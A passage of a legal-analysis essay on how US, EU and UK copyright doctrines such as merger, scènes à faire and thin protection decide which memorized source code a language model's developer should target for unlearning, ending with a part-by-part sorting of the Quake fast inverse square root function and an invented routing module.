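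Merger can apply even where other wordings exist. Scheffler and colleagues discuss *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), in which a company had used sweepstakes rules very similar to the plaintiff's. The plaintiff's text was original and could have been worded differently, but the subject was so narrow that it allowed only a limited number of versions. The court refused protection because a few people could otherwise have claimed them all.

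### Filtration: external factors

Sometimes a programmer has choices in theory, but circumstances outside the program make them. Courts deal with this under scènes à faire, a doctrine that originally covered stock scenes in fiction. The Second Circuit recalled an earlier case about works on the Hindenburg disaster, in which nobody could own scenes of German beer halls. For software, it listed the computer's mechanical specifications, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the industry that the program serves, and widely accepted programming practices. The following C statements each illustrate one of these factors:

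```c
*(volatile uint32_t *)0x40021018 |= 0x4;            // hardware
n = read(fd, buf, sizeof buf);                      // compatibility
if (hours > 40) pay += 0.5 * rate * (hours - 40);   // industry demands
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];              // common practice
```

The hardware line switches on a group of pins on the STM32F103, a common microcontroller. The chip's manufacturer chose the address and the value, and any other address would do something else. The compatibility line reads data from a file through a Unix-like operating system, so the name `read` and the order of its three arguments have to match the system's interface. Courts disagree on whether the designers of such an interface can own it. The payroll line adds the extra half-pay that US law generally requires after 40 hours in a week. A programmer could give the counter in the last line another name, but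 nearly everyone calls it `i`.

Haviv and colleagues explain that courts filter out the unprotected parts of a program as of the time of the alleged infringement, so code that was once distinctive can lose protection after it becomes an industry standard. In *Oracle v. Google* (2014), however, the Federal Circuit looked at the choices open to the author when writing the code. Which date a court uses could decide a case about a 20-year-old function that thousands of projects have since imitated.

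### Filtration: public domain material and facts

Nobody gains rights in public domain code by pasting it into a larger program. The source files of SQLite, a widely used database engine, begin with a notice that includes this sentence:

```c
/* The author disclaims copyright to this source code. */
```

If a company copies a function from SQLite into its own product and a model later reproduces that function, the company has no claim over it. The company may still own any original changes it made.

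Open-source code is different from public-domain code, because publishing code under a license does not give up the copyright. The Second Circuit's opinion is a little careless on this point. It refers to material that has entered the public domain through "freely accessible program exchanges and the like", and a defendant might wrongly argue that this describes GitHub.

The Tenth Circuit told courts to filter out everything that is not original to the plaintiff, including work that belongs to others, and this rule affects many repositories. A programmer whose file contains a function borrowed from another project has no claim when a model reproduces that function, but the function's author may have one. A model developer should therefore find out who wrote a passage before dismissing a complaint about it.

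Gates lost part of its case because courts also filter out facts. Design Flex combined published formulas with numerical constants that Gates said it had derived from thousands of hours of testing. The trial judge had given these constants special weight in finding infringement. The Tenth Circuit held that they were facts about how much load a belt can carry, which Gates had discovered rather than created. It sent the copyright claim back, partly because the trial judge had not properly filtered several other elements, such as menus and data flow. But it upheld the ruling that the constants were trade secrets and that Bando had misappropriated them. A table of measurements in a public repository would have neither copyright nor trade secret protection.

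### Comparison

The Second Circuit called what remains after filtration the "golden nugget". The court then asks whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the owner's program as a whole. The Tenth Circuit described this as mainly a judgment about quality and less about quantity. Copying a short but very important passage may be enough to infringe, but a few trivial similarities are not.

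Judge Pratt had filtered the defendant's program, but the Second Circuit said a court should start with the plaintiff's, although the mistake did not change the result. Starting with the defendant's program, it explained, wastes time on material that has nothing to do with the plaintiff and can hide a small but vital theft inside a large product. For the same reason, a developer who receives a complaint should measure what its model copied as a share of the programmer's file. A copied passage may be 1% of what the model wrote for a user and still contain most of what the programmer owned.

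Scheffler and colleagues have tried to make this comparison more exact. They measure how much easier it is to produce the defendant's work with access to the protected parts of the plaintiff's work than without it:

similarity = K(y | background) − K(y | background, x)

Here *x* is the plaintiff's work and *y* is the defendant's. The background is everything that both sides agree is free to use, including the unprotected parts of both works. K is the size in bits of the smallest program that produces *y* from the listed materials, plus a small term for its running time. If *x* doesn't help produce *y*, the two values of K are equal and the similarity is zero.

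The measure handles merger without a special rule. If there are eight sensible ways to write a function for a given task, a short program can list all eight and pick one with only three more bits, because 2³ is 8. Copying the function from the plaintiff therefore saves about three bits. Copying a 200-character comment in ordinary English might save a couple of hundred bits, because a writer could have phrased it in many ways.

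The paper's measure is less useful for filtration, the hardest part of a case, because the parties must agree on what belongs in the background before anyone can calculate anything, and deciding that is filtration. Kolmogorov complexity (K) also can't be computed exactly in general, so the paper proposes that each side submit the shortest program it can find.

### How Altai rewrote its program

Computer Associates (CA) sold a program called CA-SCHEDULER, which controlled when an IBM mainframe ran each of its jobs. IBM's mainframes used three operating systems. To avoid writing the whole program three times, CA put everything that depended on the operating system into one component, ADAPTER. The rest of the program sent its requests to ADAPTER, which translated them for the customer's operating system.

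Altai sold a competing scheduler, ZEKE. In January 1984 a programmer named Claude Arney left CA to work for Altai and took copies of ADAPTER's source code with him, in breach of his agreements with CA. He persuaded James Williams, the friend who had recruited him, that ZEKE should have a similar component, which they named OSCAR, but didn't mention where the idea came from. About 30% of the code in the first version, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER. The trial court found that nobody else at Altai knew about the copying.

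CA sued in August 1988. Arney admitted the copying, and Altai decided, on legal advice, to replace what he had copied. The Eastern District of New York gives the fullest account of the rewrite. Arney identified the modules he had taken from ADAPTER, and Altai then excluded him from the project and locked up the ADAPTER code. Williams worked out which operating system services ZEKE needed, mainly from the version of ZEKE that Altai had sold before OSCAR existed. He gave eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR a brief description of each service and its parameter list, which specifies the information that passes into and out of a routine. Altai did not let them see OSCAR 3.4 or talk to Arney during the project.

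They finished OSCAR 3.5 in mid-November 1988, after about six work-months of effort. (The appeals court dates this to 1989, but the trial judge found that all of Altai's customers had the new version by the end of July that year.)

Judge Pratt avoided the difficult question of whether any knowledge of ADAPTER had leaked into the rewrite through Williams's conversations with Arney. He assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER, found that the programmers had not taken advantage of it, and compared the two programs level by level:

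- **Code.** Almost no lines were identical.
- **Parameter lists and macros.** (A macro is a single instruction that sets off a series of operations.) A few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but too few to matter. The others were functional or in the public domain.
- **Services.** The lists overlapped because the operating system and the scheduling program required those services.
- **Organization charts.** They were similar because they were simple and obvious to anyone familiar with the programs.

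The Second Circuit agreed that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. CA argued that copyright also protects obvious expression, but the judges took "obvious" to mean that the charts followed naturally from the task, which is one way of stating the scènes à faire doctrine.

Altai still owed $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4. It had conceded that this version infringed, so neither court had to decide how much of the copied 30% was protected. The most influential opinion on filtration therefore never applied the method to verbatim copying, which is what memorized code usually involves. It presents the method as a way to compare the "non-literal" parts of programs. The Tenth Circuit's version is not limited to those parts and allows merger and scènes à faire to remove protection from source code.

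### What the rewrite implies for unlearning

The Altai decision supports unlearning that removes a programmer's wording from a model but leaves the model able to write code that performs the same task. OSCAR 3.5 did the same job as OSCAR 3.4, and Digital Law Online's *Abstraction, Filtration, Comparison*, a section of a treatise on software law, notes that its structure was also quite similar. Altai was not liable for the new version because it no longer contained the copied text and the remaining similarities were unprotected or too minor.

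The courts looked at the finished program and assumed access, which also helps developers. A developer can defend a particular output if it does not contain a substantial amount of the file's protected expression, without having to prove that the model has lost every trace of the file.

*Altai* gives much less guidance on how much a developer has to remove. Altai cautiously replaced everything that Arney had copied. The rewrite took only six work-months, which was probably less effort than arguing about each line. No court ordered Altai to replace the functional lines. A model's developer may have more reason to be selective, because the model must still be able to write common loops in other programs, while Altai only had to write one new component.

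The comparison is also imperfect because the people who wrote OSCAR 3.5 had never worked with the old code, whereas an unlearned model has already trained on the file. The closest equivalent to Altai's eight programmers would be a new model trained without the file. Unlearning is more like asking Arney to forget ADAPTER and write the new version.

That difference may not matter much for a single output, which a court can read and compare with the original, but it matters more if the court treats the weights as a copy. OSCAR 3.5 was a fixed text, so Davis could examine all of it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a model that stops reproducing a file for one prompt may still reproduce it for another. Altai could also replace every customer's copy with a free upgrade, which is not possible once a developer has published a model's weights.

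The rewrite did not end the trade secret dispute either. The Second Circuit first ruled for Altai on that claim, but after a rehearing it changed its mind and sent the claim back to the trial court, because OSCAR 3.5 might still embody CA's secrets even though it contained none of CA's protected expression. Altai had also written OSCAR 3.5 after learning of the theft from the lawsuit. The same reasoning would apply to a model trained on leaked private code.

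### When ordinary parts add up to something protected

A court that filtered a program one line at a time could exclude too much from protection. *Feist* allows copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, even though the facts themselves are free to use, and the Tenth Circuit applied the same principle to software. In its view, a program's organization may be expressive in one program and an unprotected idea in another. When a selection or arrangement is protected, the copyright covers only that selection or arrangement, and anyone can still use the parts.

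Suppose a programmer writes a tool that scores the quality of web pages:

```python
CHECKS = [
    (broken_links, 9), (missing_titles, 7), (long_paragraphs, 4),
    (tiny_text, 4), (autoplay_video, 2),
]
```

Each check is standard, and nobody can own the idea of scoring web pages, but the programmer chose these five checks from dozens of possibilities and decided how much each should count. Five is probably too few for copyright to protect the combination. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a case about glass jellyfish sculptures, the Ninth Circuit held that a combination of unprotected elements qualifies only if the elements are numerous enough, and their selection and arrangement original enough, to make the combination an original work. A list of 80 checks with weights that reflect the programmer's own taste would be more likely to qualify. If the weights came from measuring how visitors behave,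 they would be more like Gates's constants.

Copyright does not protect the order of a program's parts when the task dictates that order. A program has to open a file before reading it, so no one can claim that sequence as an arrangement. Arrangements that do qualify usually get only thin protection, so a competitor who makes a noticeably different selection does not infringe.

This makes unlearning difficult, because there may be no single line that the model has to forget. If a model reproduces the list of 80 checks with all their weights, the developer would need to stop it from producing that combination while leaving it able to write each check. Training the model to avoid the individual lines would stop it from writing code that anyone may use.

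## Where courts disagree about what is protected

The usual problem with memorized code is verbatim copying, which shortens the abstraction-filtration-comparison test. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2014), the Federal Circuit noted that when a defendant admits to literally copying a distinct part of a program, the court can concentrate on filtration. American courts disagree most about this step. The Supreme Court has rarely ruled on software copyright, so the regional appeals courts have developed their own rules, and a developer whose model is available nationwide may not know in advance which rules will apply.

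Given this uncertainty, the developer can read the law cautiously and add code to the forget set if any court that might hear the case could protect it, or read it permissively and add only code that nearly every court would protect.

### Interfaces

An interface is the set of names and rules through which a person or another program operates a piece of software. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, took the most permissive view of interfaces in *Lotus v. Borland* (1995). Borland had copied the names of the commands in Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet program, such as "Copy" and "Print", and their arrangement into more than 50 menus and submenus, so that people who knew Lotus 1-2-3 could switch to Borland's own spreadsheet. It copied none of Lotus's code. The court accepted that Lotus's programmers had made some expressive choices, but held that the menus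 were a method of operation, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright, because people used them to operate the program. The court considered it irrelevant that Lotus could have designed the menus differently. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but divided equally, which left the ruling in place without making it binding on other circuits.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), Lexmark's toner cartridges had chips with a program of at most 55 bytes that estimated how much toner was left. Static Control sold chips with an exact copy of the program so that other companies' cartridges would work in Lexmark's printers. The printer calculated a number from the program's bytes and rejected the cartridge if the number was wrong, so a rewritten program might not have worked. The Sixth Circuit threw out a preliminary injunction against Static Control. It told the trial court to ask whether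 alternative programs were practical, given the demands of efficiency and compatibility, and not merely whether they were conceivable.

The Federal Circuit had given copyists less freedom in an earlier case about a similar lock. Nintendo's game console ran a program that rejected unauthorized cartridges, and the court held in 1992 that copyright protected the program because Nintendo's programmers could have generated the unlocking signal in many ways. The two courts disagreed about whether to consider the options available to a lock's designer or those available to a competitor who wants to open the existing lock, who may have only one.

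The same disagreement decided the first appeal in *Oracle v. Google*. The Java programming language comes with ready-made functions, which its creator, Sun Microsystems, sorted into groups called packages. Each function has declaring code, which gives its name and inputs, and implementing code, which does the work. This line declares a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```java
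public static int max(int x, int y)
```

Google wanted Java programmers to find the functions they knew, under the same names, in Android, its phone operating system. It copied about 7,000 lines of declaring code from 37 Java packages and reproduced their organization, but wrote nearly all of the implementing code itself. Judge William Alsup found that 97% of the lines in Android's versions of those packages were new and held that anyone was free to use the rest, partly because Java's rules allow only one way to declare a given function.

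The Federal Circuit reversed his decision. It held that merger did not apply because Sun could have called the function `Math.maximum` or `Arith.larger` and had countless ways to group thousands of functions. The judges thought Google's wish for compatibility could matter only to fair use. They made one possible exception, for three core packages that programmers need to write useful Java programs.

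The judges also rejected the *Lotus* rule, reasoning that every program performs some function, so no program would be protected if function alone ruled out copyright. This reasoning is a little unfair to the First Circuit, which had excluded the commands people use to operate Lotus's spreadsheet but not the underlying code.

In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether copyright covers a software interface and assumed for the sake of argument that it does (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*). It then held, by six votes to two, that Google's copying was fair use.

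By the time *Google v. Oracle* reached the Supreme Court, the accepted count of copied lines was 11,500, out of 2.86 million in the Java platform, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's use of Java code was fair use*. The majority compared the copied lines with the whole platform, which made the copied share 0.4%, because the declaring code was "inseparably bound" to the implementing code (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021). The dissenting justices would have compared them with the declaring code alone, which makes the share far larger. Anyone measuring memorized code faces a similar choice, because a header file that a model reproduces in full may be a tiny fraction of its library.

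The status of the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling on protection is therefore uncertain. The Supreme Court did not overrule it, but the Federal Circuit was applying Ninth Circuit law, which the Ninth Circuit is free to interpret differently. The Supreme Court's fair use ruling may not protect other copyists, because it depended on Google having built a new platform for a different kind of device.

Calling an interface carries much less copyright risk than copying one. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (December 2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a program that works only with another owner's software is not a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that needs the owner's permission, unless it incorporates some of the owner's protected material.

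On a permissive reading of the law, declarations, command names and header files stay out of the forget set. A cautious developer might include a large interface that the model reproduces as a whole, such as several hundred declarations from a commercial library in their original order. The individual names should still stay out, because Oracle never claimed to own any single name and a model that could not produce `Math.max` would be of little use to a Java programmer.

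### Small amounts

Google had a harder time defending nine lines of implementing code. The function, rangeCheck, tests whether a requested range of positions lies within a list. The following function, written for illustration, does the same job:

```java
static void checkSpan(int size, int start, int end) {
    if (start > end) throw new IllegalArgumentException("start is after end");
    if (start < 0)   throw new IndexOutOfBoundsException("start: " + start);
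    if (end > size)  throw new IndexOutOfBoundsException("end: " + end);
}
```

The Sun engineer who wrote rangeCheck later worked for Google and contributed two files containing it to Android. Alsup, who writes programs himself, remarked at trial that he had written code like it many times. But Google had admitted the copying and argued only that it was de minimis, or too trivial for the law to notice. Oracle's expert testified that an Android device runs rangeCheck 2,600 times while powering on. The jury found that the nine lines infringed. Google pointed out that they were a minute part of 2.8 million lines, but the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict, saying that infringement requires no minimum number of lines.

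The ruling does not establish that copyright protects every nine-line function, because Google did not argue that the task dictated the code, and so nobody checked it for unprotectable parts. The three tests in such a function are unavoidable, and there are few sensible ways to order or word them. A defendant who raised merger might well have won. Oracle also gained nothing from the verdict, since the parties had agreed to zero damages.

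The Federal Circuit found conflicting Ninth Circuit decisions on whether trivial, or de minimis, copying is a defense in its own right or only a consideration in fair use. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2003), the Ninth Circuit excused the Beastie Boys for using three notes from a flute composition. In *Bell v. Wilmott* (2021), it explained that the doctrine concerns how much of the work the defendant copied, not how little the defendant used the copy. Wilmott had left a photograph of the Indianapolis skyline on a server where people could find it only with the exact address or a particular kind of image search, but the defense failed because Wilmott had copied the whole photograph. By the same reasoning, a developer probably can't excuse a memorized file by showing that the model reproduces it only for an unusual prompt.

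Copying a large share of a program can also be lawful. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), competitors of Compulife, which sells life insurance quotes, had copied 84% of the code behind a web form where people entered their age, sex and other details. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the trial court that most of that code was unprotected. The trial court had found 347 protectable lines, and the competitors had copied 27 of them, or 7.78%.

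The judges also considered some of the smaller choices that Compulife claimed as creative. They held that the variable name `BirthYear` was too obvious to be original, and that camel case, the style of running words together with capital letters, was an industry standard. They also held that merger applied to radio buttons, the small circles that let a user select one option, because the only practical alternative was a dropdown menu.

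Compulife argued that the copied lines performed key functions, but the Eleventh Circuit replied that their importance did not make them protectable. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rangeCheck ruling, where the judges relied on how often phones ran the function. The Eleventh Circuit's approach fits copyright law better, because how often a processor runs a line does not affect how expressive the line is.

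The court did find one mistake and sent the case back, because the trial judge had not considered whether the arrangement of the whole form might be protected. In January 2025, he held in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Southern District of Florida) that it was not. He found that most life insurance companies need the same information, that each answer was independent of the others, and that no comment in the code explained the order. The competitors had also moved two of the nine blocks of code to the front. Comments that explain a design may therefore help an owner both as protected text and as evidence that the arrangement was a choice.

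A developer that reads these cases permissively would leave a short function out of the forget set unless it contained something distinctive, such as an unusual comment. A cautious developer would include short functions that the model reproduces exactly and that the programmer could reasonably have written differently. Neither can rely on a fixed number of lines, because no court has set one.

### Code that became standard

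The Federal Circuit considers only the options an author had when writing the code, even if the code has since become standard. For merger, it cited a government commission's statement that copyright protects works from the moment they are fixed. That is weak support, because the start of protection has little to do with whether protection can later narrow. For scènes à faire, the court had a better precedent in a 1997 Tenth Circuit case about telephone equipment. The Tenth Circuit criticized the trial judge for asking what had justified the defendant's copying instead of what had shaped the plaintiff's design.

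Courts have not settled on the later date, that of the alleged infringement, though Haviv and colleagues treat it as settled. *Google v. Oracle*, which they cite for it, does not establish it. The justices assumed that the interface was still protected in 2021 and considered programmers' familiarity with it as part of fair use.

Other authority supports the later date. The merger rule that the Federal Circuit itself quoted applies to code that has become the only way to do a task "even though previously copyrighted", which suggests that circumstances after the code is written can matter. In *Veeck* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that anyone could copy a privately written building code once towns had adopted it as law, even though the organization that wrote it could have worded it in many other ways.

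For very short idioms, the date seldom matters. *The C Programming Language*, the 1978 textbook by Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, works through several ways to copy a string of text before arriving at this one:

```c
while (*s++ = *t++)
    ;
```

Under the Federal Circuit's approach, the other versions would count against merger, but the line is so short and efficient that a court would probably find another reason not to protect it. The date a court looks at matters more for a 40-line routine for parsing dates that programmers have been pasting into their projects since 2005. Its author could have written it in many ways, so under the Federal Circuit's approach copyright may still protect it. If a court looked at current practice instead, the author might have lost that protection.

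Even then, popularity alone would not end protection. Haviv and colleagues note that famous characters stay protected, and that expression loses protection only when it becomes generic or functional. The date routine is merely popular if programmers copy it to save time, but if other software now depends on its exact output format, the lines that produce that format have become functional.

Developers can apply the permissive rule by accident. An engineer who exempts from forgetting any passage that appears in more than, say, 1,000 repositories is judging the code by how common it is now. A cautious developer would instead identify the first author and consider what choices that person had.

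### Who has to prove it

It is often unclear whether particular lines in a file are protected, so the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof. The owner must first prove a valid copyright and copying in fact. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the first appeal in the insurance dispute, the Eleventh Circuit then required the defendant to show that the copied elements are unprotected. According to Tushnet (2020), a law professor who blogged about the ruling, the court thought it unfair to make an owner prove a negative, because code is protected when none of the reasons for excluding it applies. She objects that protection depends on creativity, which an owner can demonstrate. Her objection has some force, since *Feist* requires originality and the author can usually explain a choice better than anyone else.

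The Federal Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), an appeal from Texas, is the leading decision on the other side. SAS sells statistical software, and World Programming (WPL) wrote a competing product that runs programs written in the SAS language. SAS claimed that WPL had copied its input formats and output designs. The trial judge held a special hearing on what copyright protected. Taft's *Federal Circuit Affirms Copyright Holder's Burden May Require More Than Just Proof*, a law firm's commentary, describes the steps. SAS proved that it had a registered copyright and that WPL had copied. WPL then produced evidence that much of the material was unprotected, so SAS had to identify the parts that copyright did protect. SAS refused to separate those parts from the rest of its program and argued only that the program was creative.

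SAS lost, and the appeals court upheld the result by two votes to one. The majority wrote that SAS had to identify "with specificity" the elements it claimed. Judge Pauline Newman dissented and called the ruling a "far-reaching change", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Newman Dissents from CAFC View that SAS Failed to Show Copyrightability* (2023).

The two approaches are similar in that both make the defendant go first. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rule, as the Southern District of Florida restated it, the defendant must say why an element is unprotected and offer evidence where appropriate, though argument alone is sometimes enough. The owner then responds to that narrower point. In practice, the approaches differ in how much the defendant must show before the owner has to respond. In *SAS*, evidence about a substantial portion of the program was enough to make the owner account for the rest,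 while the Eleventh Circuit expects the defendant to address each element.

*SAS* may also matter less for memorized code than for other software disputes. SAS claimed the design of its inputs and outputs, which is hard to define precisely, whereas a programmer whose file a model has reproduced can identify the copied lines.

According to the Federal Circuit, the Ninth Circuit treats merger and scènes à faire as defenses to infringement, which the developer would have to prove, whereas the Sixth Circuit uses them to decide whether the code is copyrightable.

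A developer that leaves a line out of the forget set because it is functional should keep evidence of that, such as a hardware manual that requires the line or several independently written versions. A cautious developer would add any line without such evidence to the forget set. On a permissive reading of *SAS*, a developer could first show that much of the file is standard and then ask the owner to identify the parts that are not.

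### Thin protection

Even after filtration, courts differ on how closely an output must match before it infringes. Haviv and colleagues describe a spectrum from thick to thin protection. Thick protection applies to works full of expressive choices, such as novels, and can cover a retelling in different words. Thin protection applies to mostly factual or functional works and covers only literal or nearly identical copying.

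In the leading software case, *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), Apple claimed that Microsoft Windows copied the appearance of the Macintosh screen, with its overlapping windows and icons. Apple's license to Microsoft covered nearly all of the 189 similarities Apple listed, and little of the rest was protectable. The Ninth Circuit held that when there is so little room for expression, the defendant infringes only if its work as a whole is virtually identical to the plaintiff's.

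It is less clear when source code gets the same treatment. The Eleventh Circuit reserves the stricter standard for the arrangement of nonliteral elements, such as screen displays, and requires only substantial similarity when a defendant copies source code. The Ninth Circuit's test depends on how much room the author had for creative choice, in any medium. A configuration file whose author had only a few free choices might therefore get ordinary protection in Florida and thin protection in California.

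Thin protection can help a developer whose model changes the variable names, rewrites the comments and reorders a few functions, but not one whose model reproduces the owner's choices exactly. Some unlearning methods may produce this result by making the exact text improbable while leaving a close paraphrase likely. On a permissive reading, that may be enough for a file with few expressive choices. A cautious developer would include the paraphrases in the forget set too, because no court has said how many changes make two programs less than virtually identical.

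### European and UK law

European law is clearer about interfaces and functions. The EU's Software Directive protects the expression of a program in any form, but not the ideas and principles behind any part of it, including its interfaces. A program qualifies if it is its author's own intellectual creation. In a 2010 Czech case, the EU's Court of Justice held that expression dictated by technical function does not meet this standard, a holding close to the American merger rule.

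SAS also sued WPL in England, and the English court referred questions to the Court of Justice. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (C-406/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that the directive does not protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. WPL had never seen SAS's source code and had worked out what the program did by studying it in use. The Court added that a company might infringe by partial reproduction if it obtained the part of the source code that deals with the language or the file format and used it to write similar elements. A model trained on a program's source code is more like that company than like WPL, so functional memorization may be riskier in Europe than the main holding suggests.

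*Sony v. Datel* (C-159/23, 2024) concerned Datel's software for cheating at games on Sony's PlayStation Portable. The software changed values that a game stored in the console's memory while running, but not the game's code. For example, it gave a driver in a racing game unlimited turbo boosts. The Court of Justice held that the directive does not protect such values if they do not allow anyone to reproduce the program. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accordingly ruled against Sony in July 2025.

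The judges were not considering language models, but a copyright owner could try to argue the converse of their reasoning. A model's weights are also stored numbers, and if a user can extract a program's source code from them, they do allow someone to reproduce the program. The Munich court took a similar view of song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

In another ruling in July 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice left open how far copyright protects code that a computer generates from other code. The publisher Axel Springer argues that Adblock Plus, a browser extension that hides advertisements, unlawfully alters programs in the publisher's web pages. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established whether copyright protects the code that a browser creates when it loads a page.

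European courts can protect even short extracts. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about newspaper articles, the Court of Justice held that copying 11 words can infringe if they express the author's own intellectual creation. German courts also presume that a complex program is original, so the defendant must show that the part it copied is commonplace. A cautious forget set for Europe would therefore include short distinctive passages, but not the interfaces that the Federal Circuit protected in *Oracle*.

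The UK still applies much of the same law after leaving the EU. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that charts displayed by financial software were original even though they involved little creativity, but that only a close copy would infringe. If English judges treat source code the same way, a mostly functional file would have something like the thin protection of American law, and the developer could concentrate on exact and nearly exact copies.

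## Sorting one memorized file, part by part

In 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to reproduce a famous piece of graphics code, the fast inverse square root from the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*. Sargent (2021), in *GitHub Copilot sparks debates*, cited it as an example of Copilot copying an existing function exactly. According to DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, Copilot also attached the wrong license and credited the wrong author, V. Petkov. DeVault, who founded a company that competes with GitHub, acknowledged that the prompt was designed to provoke the copy. The prompt included `float Q_`, the start of the function's first line.

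The match is plain, so only filtration remains. The function is a good place to start because several people have investigated how it works and where it came from.

### The fast inverse square root

A game constantly needs the value 1/√x, mainly to scale directions to length 1 before it calculates lighting. Processors of the 1990s were slow at this. The function gets a good approximation in four steps:

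1. It takes the 32 bits that store the number and reads them as a whole number. Because of the way computers store fractions, this whole number is roughly proportional to the original's logarithm, plus a fixed offset.
2. It shifts the bits one place to the right, which halves the whole number.
3. It subtracts the result from a constant. Halving a logarithm and reversing its sign gives the logarithm of 1/√x, and the constant corrects for the offset.
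4. It reads the bits as a fraction again and improves this first guess with one round of Newton's method, a standard way of refining an approximate answer.

For x = 16, the first guess is about 0.2416, and Newton's method improves it to 0.2496, close to the true answer of 0.25. In *Fast Inverse Square Root* (2003), Lomont found the code about four times faster than the ordinary calculation, with an error of at most 0.18%.

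The algorithm's four steps are a process, so section 102(b) leaves them free for anyone to use. There are few sensible ways to write them in C, so under the merger doctrine most of the wording is probably unprotected too.

**The constant.** The task does not require the exact number in the best-known line, `i = 0x5f3759df - ( i >> 1 );`. Lomont tested neighboring values, found that 0x5f375a86 has a slightly smaller maximum error (0.175124% against 0.175228%), and concluded that either "works well in practice". In *Amazon's CodeWhisperer*, khim (2022), a commenter on the news site LWN, suggested that using the original number might infringe and using the better one would not, unless a program had to match *Quake*'s results exactly.

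The constant 0x5f3759df is a weak candidate for copyright protection. A programmer who tries values until the error is small is discovering something, much as Gates did when it tested how much load its belts could carry, and a single number is very little to claim. But because other numbers also work, finding this one in a program is strong evidence that the code shares an ancestor with *Quake*'s.

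**The function's variable names** are `i`, `y`, `x2`, `number` and `threehalfs`. The first two are conventional, and `threehalfs` describes its value, 1.5. The version Lomont found on a game developers' forum calls the halved input `xhalf` and writes 1.5 directly, so the author had choices, but they were small ones. The Eleventh Circuit thought the name `BirthYear` too obvious to be original, and these names are no more original.

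**The comments.** One line has the comment `// evil floating point bit level hacking`, and the next has a three-word question containing a swear word. Neither comment affects how the program runs, so these are the parts most likely to be protected. But Copyright Office regulations exclude short phrases from protection, and six words may be too few. The comment `// 1st iteration` is just a label.

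The game's source file, *q_math.c*, opens with a notice placing it under the GPL. The game's publisher, id Software, wrote hardly any of the notice. The GNU Project's *How to Use GNU Licenses for Your Own Software* provides a template that uses "Foobar" as a placeholder, which programmers replace with their own program's name. In id's file, someone replaced it in the first sentence but missed a later one, which still refers to the license that came "along with Foobar".

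After filtration, very little of this function is left for the model to forget. Copyright may still protect two comments, and it may give thin protection to the exact text as a whole.

### Who owns the function

It isn't clear that id Software owns even that much. Beyond3D's *Origin of Quake3's Fast InvSqrt()* traced the code by email. John Carmack, the game's lead programmer, replied "Not me". Gary Tarolli, a founder of the graphics company 3dfx, remembered coming across the function more than ten years earlier, rederiving it, and simulating different values for its constant, but did not claim to have invented it.

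After the article was widely read, Greg Walsh came forward. In a follow-up, Beyond3D credited him with writing the function at Ardent Computer to speed up software on its Titan graphics machine. The idea grew out of his work there with Cleve Moler, who created MATLAB. Tarolli was consulting for Ardent's main funder at the time, and he probably took the code to 3dfx, from where it reached id.

Similar methods appeared earlier. A comment in Android's *e sqrt*, a source file for computing square roots, reproduces part of a May 1986 paper by William Kahan and K.C. Ng about calculating roots with bit operations and Newton's method. In *A Brief History of InvSqrt*, Robertson (2012) points to a more general trick that James Blinn published in 1997. Robertson treated the function's author as unknown and thought the function might have evolved as several programmers passed it on.

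If Walsh wrote it as Ardent's employee, Ardent would normally have owned the copyright, and whoever acquired its assets may own it now. Id would own only what its programmers added. The copy that Beyond3D circulated lacks the joke comments and `threehalfs`, so id may have added them, though someone may equally have removed them before posting the code online. If id complained to a developer about this function, the developer could reasonably ask which parts id's employees wrote.

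Robertson also describes the function as released into the public domain. That is wrong for the *Quake* file, which id published under the GPL. A developer should check such descriptions before relying on them.

### A file of 1,000 tokens

Most source files are longer than this function and contain a wider mix of material. In this invented example, a programmer has written a Python module that plans a courier's deliveries and published it under the GPL. Other companies' programs now call it. A model reproduces all 1,000 of its tokens exactly.

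| Part of the file | Tokens | Sample line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| License header | 180 | `# This file is part of Postbag.` | Separate treatment |
| Imports | 60 | `import heapq` | Filtered out |
| Interface signatures | 140 | `def plan_day(self, orders, depot, max_hours=8):` | Disputed |
| Textbook algorithm | 120 | `dist, node = heapq.heappop(queue)` | Filtered out |
| Input and error handling | 200 | `raise ValueError("missing column: " + name)` | Filtered out |
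| Original implementation structure | 200 | `for rethink in PASSES:` | Protected |
| Comments and docstrings | 100 | `"""Plan a day that a tired courier would forgive."""` | Protected |

The imports name the libraries the module uses. A Python programmer who wants the standard priority queue has to write `heapq`, so these lines are functionally dictated.

The textbook algorithm is the method Dijkstra published in 1959 for finding the shortest route through a road network. Anyone is free to use the method, and nearly everyone who writes it in Python takes the nearest unvisited place from a queue in the same way.

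The input and error-handling code opens a file of orders, checks that it has the right columns, and reports an error if it doesn't. These are common practices, which the scènes à faire doctrine excludes from copyright protection.

The original structure is what the programmer does after she has found the shortest route:

```python
PASSES = (spare_the_stairs, settle_neighbours, leave_room_for_lunch)

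def soften(day):
    for rethink in PASSES:
        day = rethink(day)
    return day
```

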